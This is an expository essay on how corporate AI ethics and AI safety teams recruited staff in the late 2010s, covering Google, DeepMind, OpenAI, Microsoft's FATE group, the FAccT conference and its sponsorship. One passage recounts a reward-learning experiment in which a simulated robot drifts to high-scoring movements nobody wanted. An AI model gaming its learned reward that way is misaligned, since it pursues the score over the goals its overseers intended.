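# Hiring into corporate AI ethics teams and AI safety teams in the late 2010s

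## AI ethics teams, AI safety teams and the ways into them

Between about 2014 and 2020, several technology companies and AI laboratories hired people into two kinds of team to deal with the harm that AI might do. An AI ethics team studies or manages the social effects of AI, such as bias, discrimination and the question of who is accountable for automated decisions. An AI safety team does technical research on making AI systems, especially future and more capable ones, do what people intend. Some companies had both, and the two tended to recruit from different places.

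Two hires show the contrast between the ways into ethics teams and safety teams. In December 2017, Jeff Dean, then head of the research group Google Brain, pitched the computer scientist Timnit Gebru on a job at Google at a dinner held by Black in AI, a group she had co-founded, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Jan Leike joined DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, in 2016, after a doctorate in machine learning and about six months at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term future.

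Gebru and Leike both held technical doctorates, so these were not a social critic's route and an engineer's route. Gebru had studied computer vision at Stanford, according to the staff biography *Timnit Gebru*, and had then worked at Microsoft. The routes differed because Gebru was already known to researchers on bias and race in computing, and Leike to people worried about advanced AI.

### What the teams worked on

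Safety researchers worked above all on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend for it. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Leike described an experiment in teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. A formula that rewards only a good backflip is hard to write, so researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had a person watch pairs of short video clips and pick the better attempt. A second program learned to predict those choices and used its predictions to score the robot, which practised to raise its score. If people stopped giving feedback while the robot was still learning, it could drift into movements unlike any that the scoring program had learned from, score well on them, and end up doing something nobody wanted. Leike saw the work as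 a small step towards setting the goals of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do.

AI safety also covered nearer-term problems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set out an early research agenda, and Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, judged it relevant to everything from cleaning robots to higher-stakes uses. Dario Amodei, one of its lead authors and by then a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that a badly specified goal could cause the same kind of failure in a household robot as in an AGI.

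Ethics researchers mostly began with systems already in use. Kate Crawford co-founded Microsoft's FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) group. In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, she discussed software that learns from historical crime data to predict whether an offender will commit another violent crime. If the police have long stopped and arrested people of colour and poor people more often than others, those people will be over-represented in the data, and adding more of the same data will not help. Crawford concluded that bias has no quick technical fix, and that people who build systems for the courts should work closely with experts on criminal justice.

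Each view of the problem implies whom to hire. On Crawford's view, teams need sociologists and lawyers as well as programmers. Leike held that AI safety questions are machine learning questions and can be studied with the same tools, which would make machine learning researchers the obvious recruits.

People use these labels more loosely than the definitions suggest. Catherine Olsson, an engineer who moved from OpenAI to Google Brain, told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, that "AI safety" was a community of people who liked the phrase rather than a single field. Her own group at Google studied how to stop tiny changes to an image from fooling machine learning systems, which many people would count as safety research. Yet Google's AI division had no team called "AI Safety" at the time, according to *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide Olsson wrote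 for 80,000 Hours.

### Five teams and their dates

Only one of the five main teams has an exact starting date. Legassick and Harding (2017) announced their unit in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* on 3 October 2017. Verity Harding had led public policy for Google's European business and Sean Legassick was a technology consultant, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). Crawford said in February 2018 that FATE was coming into its third year, and a little later that it was three years old. Leike joined DeepMind's safety team together with Viktoriya Krakovna and Pedro Ortega, and Business Insider, reporting their arrival, said it was unclear when the team had formed. Amodei arrived at OpenAI around July 2016. His first colleague on safety, Paul Christiano, joined in 2017, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety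 official to its board* (2026).

| Team | Kind | Began | Early staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATE, Microsoft Research, New York | Ethics | About 2015 | Four people in February 2018 | Microsoft Research |
| DeepMind's safety team | Safety | By 2016 | "Very small" when Leike applied | Wiblin and Harris |
| OpenAI's safety team | Safety | 2016–17 | Two people in July 2017, a third about to start | Wiblin |
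| Google's Ethical AI team | Ethics | 2017 | Margaret Mitchell and two colleagues who asked her to manage them | Bloomberg |
| DeepMind Ethics & Society | Ethics | October 2017 | Eight people, with a plan to triple | SiliconANGLE |

OpenAI was a company only in a loose sense for much of this period. In 2017 it was a nonprofit funded by donations, chiefly from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dustin Moskovitz. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). It did this partly to recruit, because the new arm could offer staff something like start-up equity. The arm employed about 100 people in three areas: capabilities, safety and policy.

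### How a research hire worked

The way into a research job often began with a conversation. Dean approached Gebru in person, and Mitchell then asked her to co-lead the Ethical AI team, which Gebru said was what drew her. Daniel Ziegler, a programmer who had left a doctorate at Stanford, talked to Amodei before he had done any serious work in machine learning. On Amodei's advice, he spent about six weeks full time reading papers with a housemate and rebuilding the main algorithms in them. He then interviewed at OpenAI and got the job. Drawing on this episode, Olsson's guide advised readers to write to the team they wanted to join, describe what they planned to study, and ask for comments. That is good advice for people who already know that the team exists and who runs it, and a hiring pipeline, the route from a community or course of training to a job, starts with that knowledge.

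DeepMind then quizzed candidates on computer science, mathematics, statistics and machine learning. All three of the company's founders also interviewed Leike, though he called his case atypical because the safety team was still very new. OpenAI applicants sat a test, and Amodei thought the best way to prepare was to take a model from a recent paper and get it working quickly. Leike disagreed, putting more weight on having ideas, becoming obsessed with questions nobody can answer, and explaining new thoughts clearly.

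Their disagreement makes more sense given that the laboratories had two grades of research job, since Amodei's test is a way to find good engineers and Leike was describing a scientist. A research scientist usually needed a doctorate and set the direction of research. A research engineer needed strong programming skills and turned the ideas into working code. Ziegler, an engineer, said he took ideas from the researchers on OpenAI's safety team, built prototypes and found out what mattered. Leike said the engineers at DeepMind were skilled enough at this to free the scientists to think about larger questions.

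Leike said that DeepMind did not really care about the doctorate itself but saw it as a sign of research skills that people seldom picked up alone. Those who tried early on to be independent safety researchers tended not to succeed. A doctorate took five or six years in the United States, or three or four in Europe on top of a master's degree. Amodei said that Google wanted one for some positions but did not much mind the subject, whereas OpenAI did not care a great deal either way. Google Brain's one-year residency gave some people a substitute. For engineers, Olsson's guide listed as requirements a bachelor's degree or comparable experience, the ability to pass a Google software engineering interview, and an interest in working on AI safety.

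That last item is a nontechnical requirement for being hired. Leike complained that too few people had both the training and the enthusiasm for safety. But employers may not have applied the requirement strictly. Amodei told listeners not to worry about cultural fit if they had skill and passion for the work, and he said OpenAI's staff held a wide range of views on safety.

Ethics teams with a research role had their own academic requirements. In about 2018, Microsoft Research advertised a postdoctoral post in FATE and asked for publications in leading journals or conferences and service on programme committees, editorial boards and advisory panels. Candidates depend on other scholars for these credentials, so those scholars in effect did part of Microsoft's vetting. The founders of DeepMind Ethics & Society wanted a wider range of people, including experts from the humanities and social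 sciences and voices from civil society.

### Three communities

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Its followers compare causes and favour problems that are large, that few people are working on and that more work would help solve. Risk from advanced AI came to rank near the top because they thought that it might threaten human survival and that hardly anyone was working on it. The movement could serve as a feeder network, a community where a team repeatedly finds candidates. It ran a conference, Effective Altruism Global, whose organisers favoured applicants who already knew the key ideas, and a grants programme that could pay an engineer's living costs during retraining. Open Philanthropy (2017), a funder with close ties to the movement, also made a grant to OpenAI and expected the main benefit to come from the partnership,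 especially from having a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

The rationalist community overlaps with effective altruism but has separate origins. Its centre was LessWrong, a web forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better, and many of its members came to see advanced AI as a grave danger. Yudkowsky had also co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which worked more on logic and decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, than on machine learning experiments. In 2016, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, ten MIRI members flew to Oxford for a week to work on how to control AI. The two institutes then held a 22-day colloquium in Berkeley that drew more than fifty people from 25 institutions, including some in industry. Amodei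 thought an AI catastrophe was possible but rejected the view, which he associated with MIRI, that it was the likely outcome.

The fairness research community took shape at academic meetings. Hanna Wallach, another founder of FATE, spoke on fairness, accountability and transparency at a leading machine learning conference in 2014, according to Microsoft's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. A workshop series, FAT/ML, led to a full conference, FAT*, which first met in 2018 and took the name FAccT after its 2020 meeting. Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, described it as a computer science conference that set out to bring in other disciplines. That mix of disciplines helped produce a distinction between kinds of harm, drawn by Crawford, Wallach and two colleagues. Computer scientists had mostly studied cases in which a system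 denies somebody a job, bail or a loan. The four researchers added harms of representation, such as an image search for "CEO" that returns white men in suits and shows a Barbie doll as the first woman. Company staff helped run the field as well as recruiting from it. ACM FAccT's list of its 2019 committees includes people from Microsoft, university researchers and a member of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

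### Four questions and the evidence for them

Recruits from these communities may have shaped what the teams worked on, with those from fairness research leading a team to study discrimination and those from effective altruism leading it to study AGI. But a company may instead have chosen a problem first and then looked for people who could work on it, in which case the hiring explains little. Telling the two apart requires knowing where each team found its people, how it selected them, what they then studied, and whether they felt answerable to their employer, a profession, an affected group, a movement, a mission or something else.

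The evidence is mostly what people have said about the teams in interviews, career advice, staff biographies and journalism. There is also one interview study, in which Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd spoke to "ethics owners", their term for employees responsible for ethics across a company's products or departments. No complete record of hires is known for any of the teams. The teams were also tiny. OpenAI's safety team at one point had two members, so a third could change its character and percentages would be meaningless.

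The people who give career interviews are also the ones who got the job. Ziegler prepared for six weeks and succeeded, and he and Olsson expected that others could do the same. They may have been right, but 80,000 Hours wanted its listeners to try, and nobody counted the people who followed the same plan and failed.

Timing especially skews the comparison of loyalties. Ziegler had been at OpenAI for about four months when he spoke, and Amodei for about a year. The fullest account of Google's Ethical AI team comes from Bloomberg's interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees and outside academics, published after Gebru's departure in December 2020 had split the team. New recruits on a podcast will sound more content with their employer than employees whose team has split, whatever community they came from.

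## The academic and civil-rights networks that supplied ethics researchers

Researchers studying fairness in machine learning were meeting before most companies had an ethics team to hire them. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, and Solon Barocas, who studied the ethics and policy of data, held the first FAT/ML workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014, at the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). They were responding to a White House review from earlier that year, which had warned that decisions based on big data could discriminate unintentionally. According to NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the review called for more "technical expertise to stop discrimination", and most of the questions Hardt and Barocas set were for programmers, such as how a system can classify people accurately without discriminatory bias and what a formal definition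 of fairness would look like.

The talks ranged more widely. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who sat on the closing panel, described them in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) on her blog, mathbabe. Michael Tschantz presented an experiment he had done with Anupam Datta using fake web users who differed only in sex. Google showed the "men" far more ads about jobs paying over $200,000, although the ads were for career coaching and the advertisers may have chosen to target men. Sorelle Friedler and two colleagues proposed ranking applicants within their own group, so that a selector compares a woman's rank among women with a man's rank among men. O'Neil thought this amounted to affirmative action and liked it. David Robinson and Harlan Yu talked about their work with civil-rights groups in Washington.

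Many of these speakers were soon deciding what the field published. Barocas was general chair of the first full FAT* conference, held at New York University's law school in February 2018, and Friedler co-chaired its programme committee. Datta and one of Friedler's co-authors ran tracks, and Tschantz and Robinson reviewed papers, according to FAccT's list of that year's committees. More than 450 people were due to hear 17 papers.

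The conference gave researchers without contacts in a company a way to become known. Reviewers judged papers without seeing the authors' names, and a researcher who published there might later join the reviewing committee. Microsoft asked for publications and committee service when it advertised its postdoctoral post in FATE. Employees of potential employers also helped select papers. Five of the 46 reviewers in 2018 worked for Microsoft or IBM. In 2019, three of the four people in charge of papers on applications came from Google or Microsoft, including Margaret Mitchell of Google's Ethical AI team, according to ACM FAccT.

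The committee gave one prize to a mathematical paper on how much accuracy a classifier loses when its designers also require it to be fair. The other went to a case study of software that helped staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. Friedler praised the case study for combining statistics with social context and said the organisers hoped to see more work like it.

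### How many were computer scientists

Most people at the early fairness meetings came from computing. At the 2018 meeting, 13 of the 15 track chairs handled computing topics such as machine learning, databases and algorithm auditing. The other two, danah boyd and the law professor Ryan Calo, shared a single track for law, policy and social science. Only about a dozen of the 46 reviewers, including the sociologist Karen Levy and several law professors, worked mainly in law, social science or communication. This count is approximate because the committee list gives employers, not disciplines.

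The organisers tried to change this. Before the first conference, boyd advertised her track on a mailing list of internet researchers and pointed out that authors could keep their papers out of the published proceedings. Computer scientists count a conference paper as a proper publication, but many social scientists need journal articles, and journals may refuse work already published elsewhere. In 2020 the organisers also set up separate selection committees for law and for the social sciences and humanities, but FAccT (2020) still described the programme as "centered on computer science".

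The best figures come from *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 224 papers from the 2018 to 2021 conferences. It classed 61.3% as science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 29.7% as humanities, social science or arts, and 9.9% as law. The share of legal, social and ethical work grew over the four years. However, a paper's subject is an imperfect guide to its author's training. Timnit Gebru, for example, had a doctorate in computer vision but co-wrote a paper for the 2020 conference on what people who collect data for machine learning could learn from archives.

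Laufer and colleagues also surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers. Three-quarters of those who answered claimed technical expertise and 39% claimed expertise in the humanities, social sciences or arts; some claimed both. Only 60 of the 918 people emailed replied, so the survey is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the committee lists and the papers.

A company that looked for ethics researchers at FAT* would therefore mostly have met people who, like Gebru, had technical training. They differed from candidates for safety teams in the subject they had chosen and the people they associated with. About 69% of the papers dealt with fairness, most often with unequal outcomes between social groups. The researchers may also have shared political views. Of the 54 survey respondents who described their politics, two-thirds called themselves liberal and none chose conservative or libertarian.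 The conference never required such views, but a newcomer would have noticed that they were common.

### Data & Society and AI Now

Social scientists and lawyers had better prospects at two research institutes in New York. danah boyd founded the first, Data & Society, in 2014 while working for Microsoft Research. She had changed disciplines herself, taking a first degree in computer science and then a doctorate at Berkeley's School of Information, according to EPIC's *danah boyd*.

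Data & Society (2014) announced its first twelve fellows, who included a librarian, an artist, a historian of public health and an editor at the news site Quartz. Martha Poon, a social scientist, studied how credit scoring affects who can borrow. Seeta Peña Gangadharan worked on data profiling and discrimination against marginalised groups. None joined as a machine learning researcher. Fellows pursued their own projects and helped to shape the institute's agenda, so a sociologist could spend a year studying algorithms without having to convince a computer science department that the work counted as research.

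Levy, another of the twelve, was then finishing a doctorate in sociology at Princeton and already had a law degree. She studied how employers and officials use digital monitoring to enforce rules. By 2018 she was at Cornell, reviewing for FAT* and chairing a tutorial session meant to translate between computing and social science. Unlike Levy, Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at Data & Society, moved to a company. She co-wrote a 2020 conference paper on how hospital staff worked with a deep learning tool, and by 2023 she was at Google. She could offer an employer skill in field research, the long observation of how people use a system, which few computer scientists had learned to do.

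People also moved from companies into these networks. Lani Cossette, a senior attorney at Microsoft, was one of the first fellows and came to record the experiences of entrepreneurs building privacy services. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, held a fellowship in 2015–16 for her work on preventing discrimination in machine learning, according to Haverford College.

The AI Now Institute opened at New York University on 15 November 2017 to study the social implications of AI, as NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* reported. Its founders were Kate Crawford, of Microsoft's FATE group, and Meredith Whittaker, who had started Google's Open Research group. Their hires included Rashida Richardson, a lawyer from the New York Civil Liberties Union. When the institute opened, FAT/ML had been running for three years and the first FAT* conference was three months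 away, so Gershgorn (2017) exaggerated in writing, in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger than code*, that there was almost no academic or corporate research on how AI affects society.

Employees of Microsoft and Google had founded both institutes and still held their company jobs, so the companies and their critics already overlapped. A young researcher at either institute worked for someone who knew from the inside how a technology company hired and could vouch for a candidate there.

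### Civil-rights and human-rights groups

Civil-rights organisations had taken up the subject before the first FAT/ML workshop. In February 2014 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American advocacy groups, joined others in issuing principles on big data, calling for fairness in automated decisions and an end to high-tech profiling. According to mathbabe, Robinson and Yu helped to draft the principles and played an important part in the White House review. They ran what became Upturn, a small Washington organisation that explained technology to advocates and policymakers.

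Their skill was unusual. At the workshop, they and the audience discussed how to explain a biased algorithm to members of Congress, and agreed that they needed stories of innocent people whom such systems had wronged. A fairness theorem would not help Congress understand the problem. Someone trusted by civil-rights groups could bring those cases to researchers and take the research back to the groups.

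Researchers at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to evidence of human-rights abuses, had a more familiar scientific training. Kristian Lum, a statistician there, reviewed for the first FAT* conference and sat on the executive committee for the second. She and William Isaac, who advised HRDAG before he joined DeepMind, had tested a predictive policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to Black and poor neighbourhoods, although surveys suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread across the city. In 2020 Lum and two colleagues presented a study of "overbooking", in which police book people on charges that do not hold up. They measured how much this affected a tool that advises judges on whom to release before trial.

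Isaac's work of this kind led to a company job when the first teams were forming. Robinson was still at Upturn in 2019, and a 2023 list of the conference's steering committee gives his affiliation as OpenAI. Companies could also recruit from government regulators. The 2018 programme lists one speaker, Kelly Trindel, under both the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, and pymetrics, a firm that sells software for screening job applicants. An expert on illegal discrimination is useful to such a firm. These individual cases suggest that far fewer recruits came from advocacy and regulation than from universities.

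### Black in AI

Gebru and Rediet Abebe, then a doctoral student at Cornell, founded Black in AI in 2017. At NIPS the year before, Gebru had counted about half a dozen Black people among the thousands attending. The group began holding a workshop alongside the conference for Black researchers to present their work and meet one another.

Black in AI was open to people from every part of the field. The co-chairs of its 2018 workshop came from Google, Microsoft, the shopping site Etsy, the US Naval Research Laboratory and a medical school, as well as from universities. Many members had no particular interest in ethics. The group appealed to recruiters because it brought together capable researchers whom the usual networks of supervisors and former classmates tended to miss. Jeff Dean, for example, approached Gebru at one of its dinners.

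Black in AI and the FAT* fairness meetings were separate networks, although Gebru had a place in both. Newcomers could join Black in AI while working on a subject such as robotics, but they needed a paper on a topic such as discrimination to enter FAT*.

### Microsoft's New York laboratory

Microsoft Research's New York laboratory employed several of these people alongside colleagues from other disciplines. Hanna Wallach described herself as a machine learning researcher by training in her 2014 workshop talk, *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*. She had since moved into computational social science, which uses large datasets to study society, and held posts at both Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. She argued that averages across a large dataset can hide what happens to smaller groups within it. She wanted social scientists to work directly with the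 people who build models. O'Neil liked the idea but doubted that it would spread to other employers, writing that Microsoft and Bell Labs had a history of employing social scientists and banks did not.

Barocas began in academia. He took his doctorate in media, culture and communication at New York University, where he helped to organise a 2013 conference on how algorithms govern people. He then held postdoctoral posts at Princeton and at Microsoft's New York lab. A 2017 workshop listed him at both Microsoft and Cornell, where he became an assistant professor. By 2022 Microsoft was again listing him among its researchers. Researchers could move between companies and universities more than once, as he did while continuing to run the field's main meeting.

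Gebru turned to algorithmic bias during her postdoc in the FATE group. According to Gebru, she had designed circuits for Apple, including some for the first iPad, before her doctorate at Stanford, where she mined public images for information about society. During the postdoc, she and Joy Buolamwini wrote a paper for the first FAT* conference on commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The products they tested, including one from Microsoft, made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. By the time she left for Google, anyone hiring for an ethics team would have known the paper.

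The conference's committee lists show other people changing jobs. Luke Stark, who studied media and technology, was at Dartmouth College on the 2018 list and at Microsoft on the next. Between the same two lists, Alexandra Olteanu moved from IBM to Microsoft, and Jamie Morgenstern left Microsoft for Georgia Tech. People moved both into and out of company research, as one would expect of a laboratory whose postdocs were temporary.

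### Who paid, and whether it mattered

Companies paid for a good part of these networks. Google, Facebook Research and the software firm H2O.ai helped fund the first FAT* conference, along with the MacArthur Foundation and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, according to FAccT. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that Google sponsored all of the first three conferences and that Microsoft and Facebook sponsored two each. Data & Society received $1.2 million from MacArthur and further support from the Gates, Omidyar and Ford philanthropies, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society*. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site hostile to the institute, says in its profile *Data & Society* that the institute also started with a gift from Microsoft.

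Sponsors could use the conference to recruit. FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* listed what sponsors received at each level in 2019. For $50,000, a company got five free places and access to a database of names and contact details for attendees who had agreed to share them. For $75,000, it got eight places and its logo on display at a lunch. The organisers asked sponsors not to use the database to invite selected people to exclusive parties, which suggests they knew that technology companies recruited this way.

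Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academic research to the tobacco industry's funding of health research. They argued that scholars who need grants will drift towards questions that funders like, whether or not anybody intends it. At four leading computer science departments, they found 33 faculty members who had published at least one paper on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace. Of these, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies.

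That figure is less damning than it sounds, because by the same count 48 of the 83 AI faculty with known funding, also 58%, had taken such money. Companies were paying for AI research in general, and people who wrote about ethics got no special treatment. The sample also includes only computer scientists at rich universities, so it doesn't cover the sociologists at Data & Society or the staff of Upturn.

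In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) pointed out that technology firms paid the salaries of many of the conference's organisers. They argued that company involvement encouraged researchers to treat harm as a fault in data or models, and left little room for the people harmed to speak for themselves. If they were right, the conference favoured candidates who could repair a dataset over those whose main strength was their standing with an affected group. Technical work did predominate among the conference's papers, which gives their argument some support. But the first workshop had addressed its questions to programmers before the conference had any sponsors, so computer scientists' preference for technical work did not depend on Google's funding.

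The organisers replied that sponsors had no say over papers, speakers or committees and could not choose how the conference spent their money. Buolamwini and Gebru's paper is at least one case of a company's postdoc publishing unwelcome results about that company's product. The organisers' reply is a reasonable defence of the programme's independence, but it does not address recruitment, because a sponsor with a list of contacts can recruit without influencing which papers are accepted. Barocas and Hildebrandt later conceded the point in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023), which listed "steering career paths" among the risks of taking sponsors' money.

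They still saw reasons to take industry money. In 2022 the bare essentials of the conference cost $386,500, while registration fees brought in $187,000. Higher fees would have hurt students and members of civil society most. Relying on foundations instead could have meant competing for grants with the civil-society groups that do frontline work, and many foundations got their own money from industry. Barocas worked for Microsoft, so he had an interest in the decision. But the worry about competing for grants was fair, because organisations like Upturn and HRDAG relied on foundations and had no income from conference fees.

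## How Google staffed its Ethical AI team

Margaret Mitchell, who founded Google's Ethical AI team, became interested in AI ethics after finding faults in her own software. In 2015 she was at Microsoft, building an app that describes the world aloud to blind people. According to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), one system she was training described a pale-skinned figure as a "person" and a dark-skinned one as a "Black person". In another test, a picture of a burning oil depot got the caption "great view". Mitchell thought nobody else was dealing with such problems, and in 2016 she moved to Google to work on them full time.

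A couple of weeks before Mitchell arrived, Google published its first paper on fairness in machine learning. It was about how a system that predicts, say, who will default on a loan could treat people equally whatever their race or gender. Managers had delayed it for months while they debated whether the company should publicly discuss discrimination by software. Mitchell soon met the same caution with her own first paper at Google, which was about detecting smiles equally well on people of different races and genders. She chose smiles partly because people think of them as pleasant, but she still had to attend rounds of meetings with lawyers.

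In 2017 two colleagues who wanted to make Google's AI products more ethical asked Mitchell to become their manager, and the three became the first Ethical AI team. Alex Hanna, a sociologist who joined later, told Bloomberg that the team existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because Google was being generous. Mitchell had some help from other employees, who were already forming working groups on responsible AI. She had picked the problem before she arrived, and Google let her build a team around it rather than picking a problem itself and advertising for people to solve it.

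### Recruiting Timnit Gebru

An acquaintance introduced Mitchell and Gebru by email in 2017, when Gebru was about to join Microsoft, and they quickly became friends. That December, Mitchell looked after the people joining by video at the first Black in AI workshop, in Long Beach, California. The dinner afterwards was on the *Queen Mary*, an old ocean liner docked there. Jeff Dean came with Samy Bengio, another senior researcher at Google Brain, and they suggested that Gebru consider joining their group.

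Dean and Bengio's interest in Gebru predated the publicity from her study of commercial face software, which did not appear until the following February. She already had a strong record in computer vision. For her doctorate, she and her collaborators had trained a system to recognise makes of car in Google Street View. They found 22 million cars in 200 American cities and used them to estimate the income, race and voting habits of the people who lived nearby. Even an AI laboratory with no interest in ethics would have wanted to hire her for that work. Mitchell asked her to consider the Ethical AI team specifically, after Gebru's work at Microsoft on documenting datasets had raised her standing among fairness researchers.

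Gebru had reasons to refuse the job. Several women who had worked at Google Brain told her about harassment and bullying there, and said managers had dismissed their complaints. At a Google party in 2015, strangers in Google Research T-shirts had grabbed her for a hug, kissed her cheek and taken photographs. Google employees were protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with machine learning, and Gebru signed a letter from outside researchers urging the company to withdraw. Google also wanted her to start at a lower level than she thought her experience justified.

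Gebru considered turning the job down until Mitchell offered to share leadership of the team. She reasoned that she could stay close to Mitchell, choose her other collaborators carefully and try to ignore the rest. She started in September 2018, wary of the company.

An approach from the head of the laboratory had got Gebru an offer, but the argument about her level continued after she arrived. She told Dean that a man with less experience had recently joined Google Brain in a more senior position. Dean disputed that Google was systematically placing women too low, but he looked into her case and Google promoted her. He said the hiring committee had not seen all of her résumé, but Gebru doubted that explanation.

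### Where the other members came from

Gebru and Mitchell persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists as well as the usual computer science PhDs. The team gained positions under Dean and grew to about a dozen people. Simonite reports that members took pride in being more varied in gender, race and academic background than the rest of Google. Gebru said that many of them would otherwise not have been at Google, or perhaps in the technology industry.

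Hanna, by contrast, was already at Google before she joined the team. She had earned a doctorate in sociology at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and spent two years as an assistant professor in Toronto. She then joined Google as a technical curriculum developer, according to Hunter College's *End of Semester Inspiration*, and worked on machine learning courses for its cloud business, according to PyData's *Alex Hanna*. By December 2020 she was a senior research scientist on the Ethical AI team, according to UW-Madison's *Alex Hanna (Ph.D. ’16) Named One of 100 Brilliant Women in AI* (2020). She could also do technical work. Her dissertation was a machine learning system for collecting data about protests, and DAIR's *Alex Hanna* lists a first degree in computer science and mathematics alongside one in sociology.

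Some of the team's co-authors had also moved from other parts of the company. Ben Hutchinson spent ten years on products such as Maps and Search before moving into research, according to Google Research's *Ben Hutchinson*. Andrew Zaldivar had worked in Trust and Safety, where he used machine learning to fight abuse of Google's products, according to Google Research's *Andrew Zaldivar*. Andrew Smart came from outside Google and had worked for Honeywell Aerospace, the drug company Novartis and Twitter, according to MINT Lab's *Andrew Smart*.

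Jamila Smith-Loud made the biggest career change. She was a manager at the Advancement Project, a civil-rights nonprofit in Los Angeles, and thought of Google as a company for engineers. She told Reeve, in *Building fairness, trust and safety into machine learning*, that she then met a woman at a conference who worked on criminal justice for Google's public policy department. Reading about the company's support for racial-justice organisations also helped convince her that she might fit in. She applied and joined Trust and Safety to advise product teams on fairness. Through this work she became an ally and co-author of the Ethical AI researchers, who were in another part of Google.

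Remi Denton, who then published as Emily Denton, is the fourth researcher whom a biography places in the team, after Mitchell, Gebru and Hanna. Denton had a doctorate in machine learning from New York University, according to Caltech's *A Fireside Chat with Emily Denton* (2021).

| Person | Training | Group at Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Mitchell | Computer science, specialising in software that describes images in words | Ethical AI, founder and co-lead | Simonite |
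| Timnit Gebru | Doctorate in computer vision | Ethical AI, co-lead | Gebru |
| Alex Hanna | Doctorate in sociology; first degrees in computer science and mathematics, and in sociology | Ethical AI | DAIR; Hunter College |
| Remi Denton | Doctorate in machine learning | Ethical AI | Caltech |
| Jamila Smith-Loud | Law degree | Trust and Safety when interviewed | Reeve |
| Andrew Smart | Anthropology and philosophy; master's in cognitive science | Google Research, exact team unclear | MINT Lab |
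| Ben Hutchinson | Doctorate in language processing; first degrees in linguistics and mathematics | Google Research, exact team unclear | Google Research |
| Andrew Zaldivar | Doctorate in cognitive neuroscience | Google Research, exact team unclear | Google Research |

Both leaders had technical doctorates, and all four confirmed members, including the sociologist, had some technical training. The team mixed disciplines and had a strong computing side, much like the fairness conference. These four are only a third of the team, though, and the rest may include the anthropologists whom Gebru and Mitchell wanted to hire.

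Google's own workforce was also one of the team's main sources of recruits. Mitchell's first two recruits and Hanna already worked at Google before they joined her. Such employees had already passed Google's hiring process for another job, and could hear about the team from a colleague instead of at a conference.

### Model Cards

One of the team's best-known ideas came from Gebru's years as an electrical engineer. At Apple, she and her colleagues had read a standard data sheet listing the properties of each component they considered using. People who trained machine learning systems had nothing like this for their data and generally used whatever was easiest to get. At Microsoft, Gebru and several colleagues proposed "Datasheets for Datasets", a list of questions about how a dataset was collected, what it contained and whether it concerned people.

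In January 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven co-authors extended the idea from the data to the finished system in "Model Cards for Model Reporting". A model card is a short document that explains how developers built a model, what they intended it to do and how well it works for different groups. Reporting results for each group matters because, as Hanna Wallach had argued, averages can hide small groups. A smile detector could be wrong about every face in a group that makes up 5% of the test photographs and still be right 95% of the time overall.

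The example card in the paper was for a smile detector, the subject of Mitchell's first research at Google. She also knew that the company's engineers liked launching new tools. Her team gave the cards a deliberately neutral name and promoted them to other departments almost as a product. Google's cloud business adopted them and used one to tell the public how well its face detection worked on different kinds of images. None of this required a sociologist, since the team could rely on a computer scientist's test case and the engineers' habit of launching tools.

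### The paper on race

Hanna's training mattered much more to a paper on how fairness researchers use race. They often compare a system's results across groups. One rule, demographic parity, requires the system to give a favourable prediction to the same share of each group. Another, equality of odds, requires equal rates of false positives and equal rates of false negatives across groups. Applying either rule to race requires data that assign everyone to a racial group, and most researchers used those labels without questioning them.

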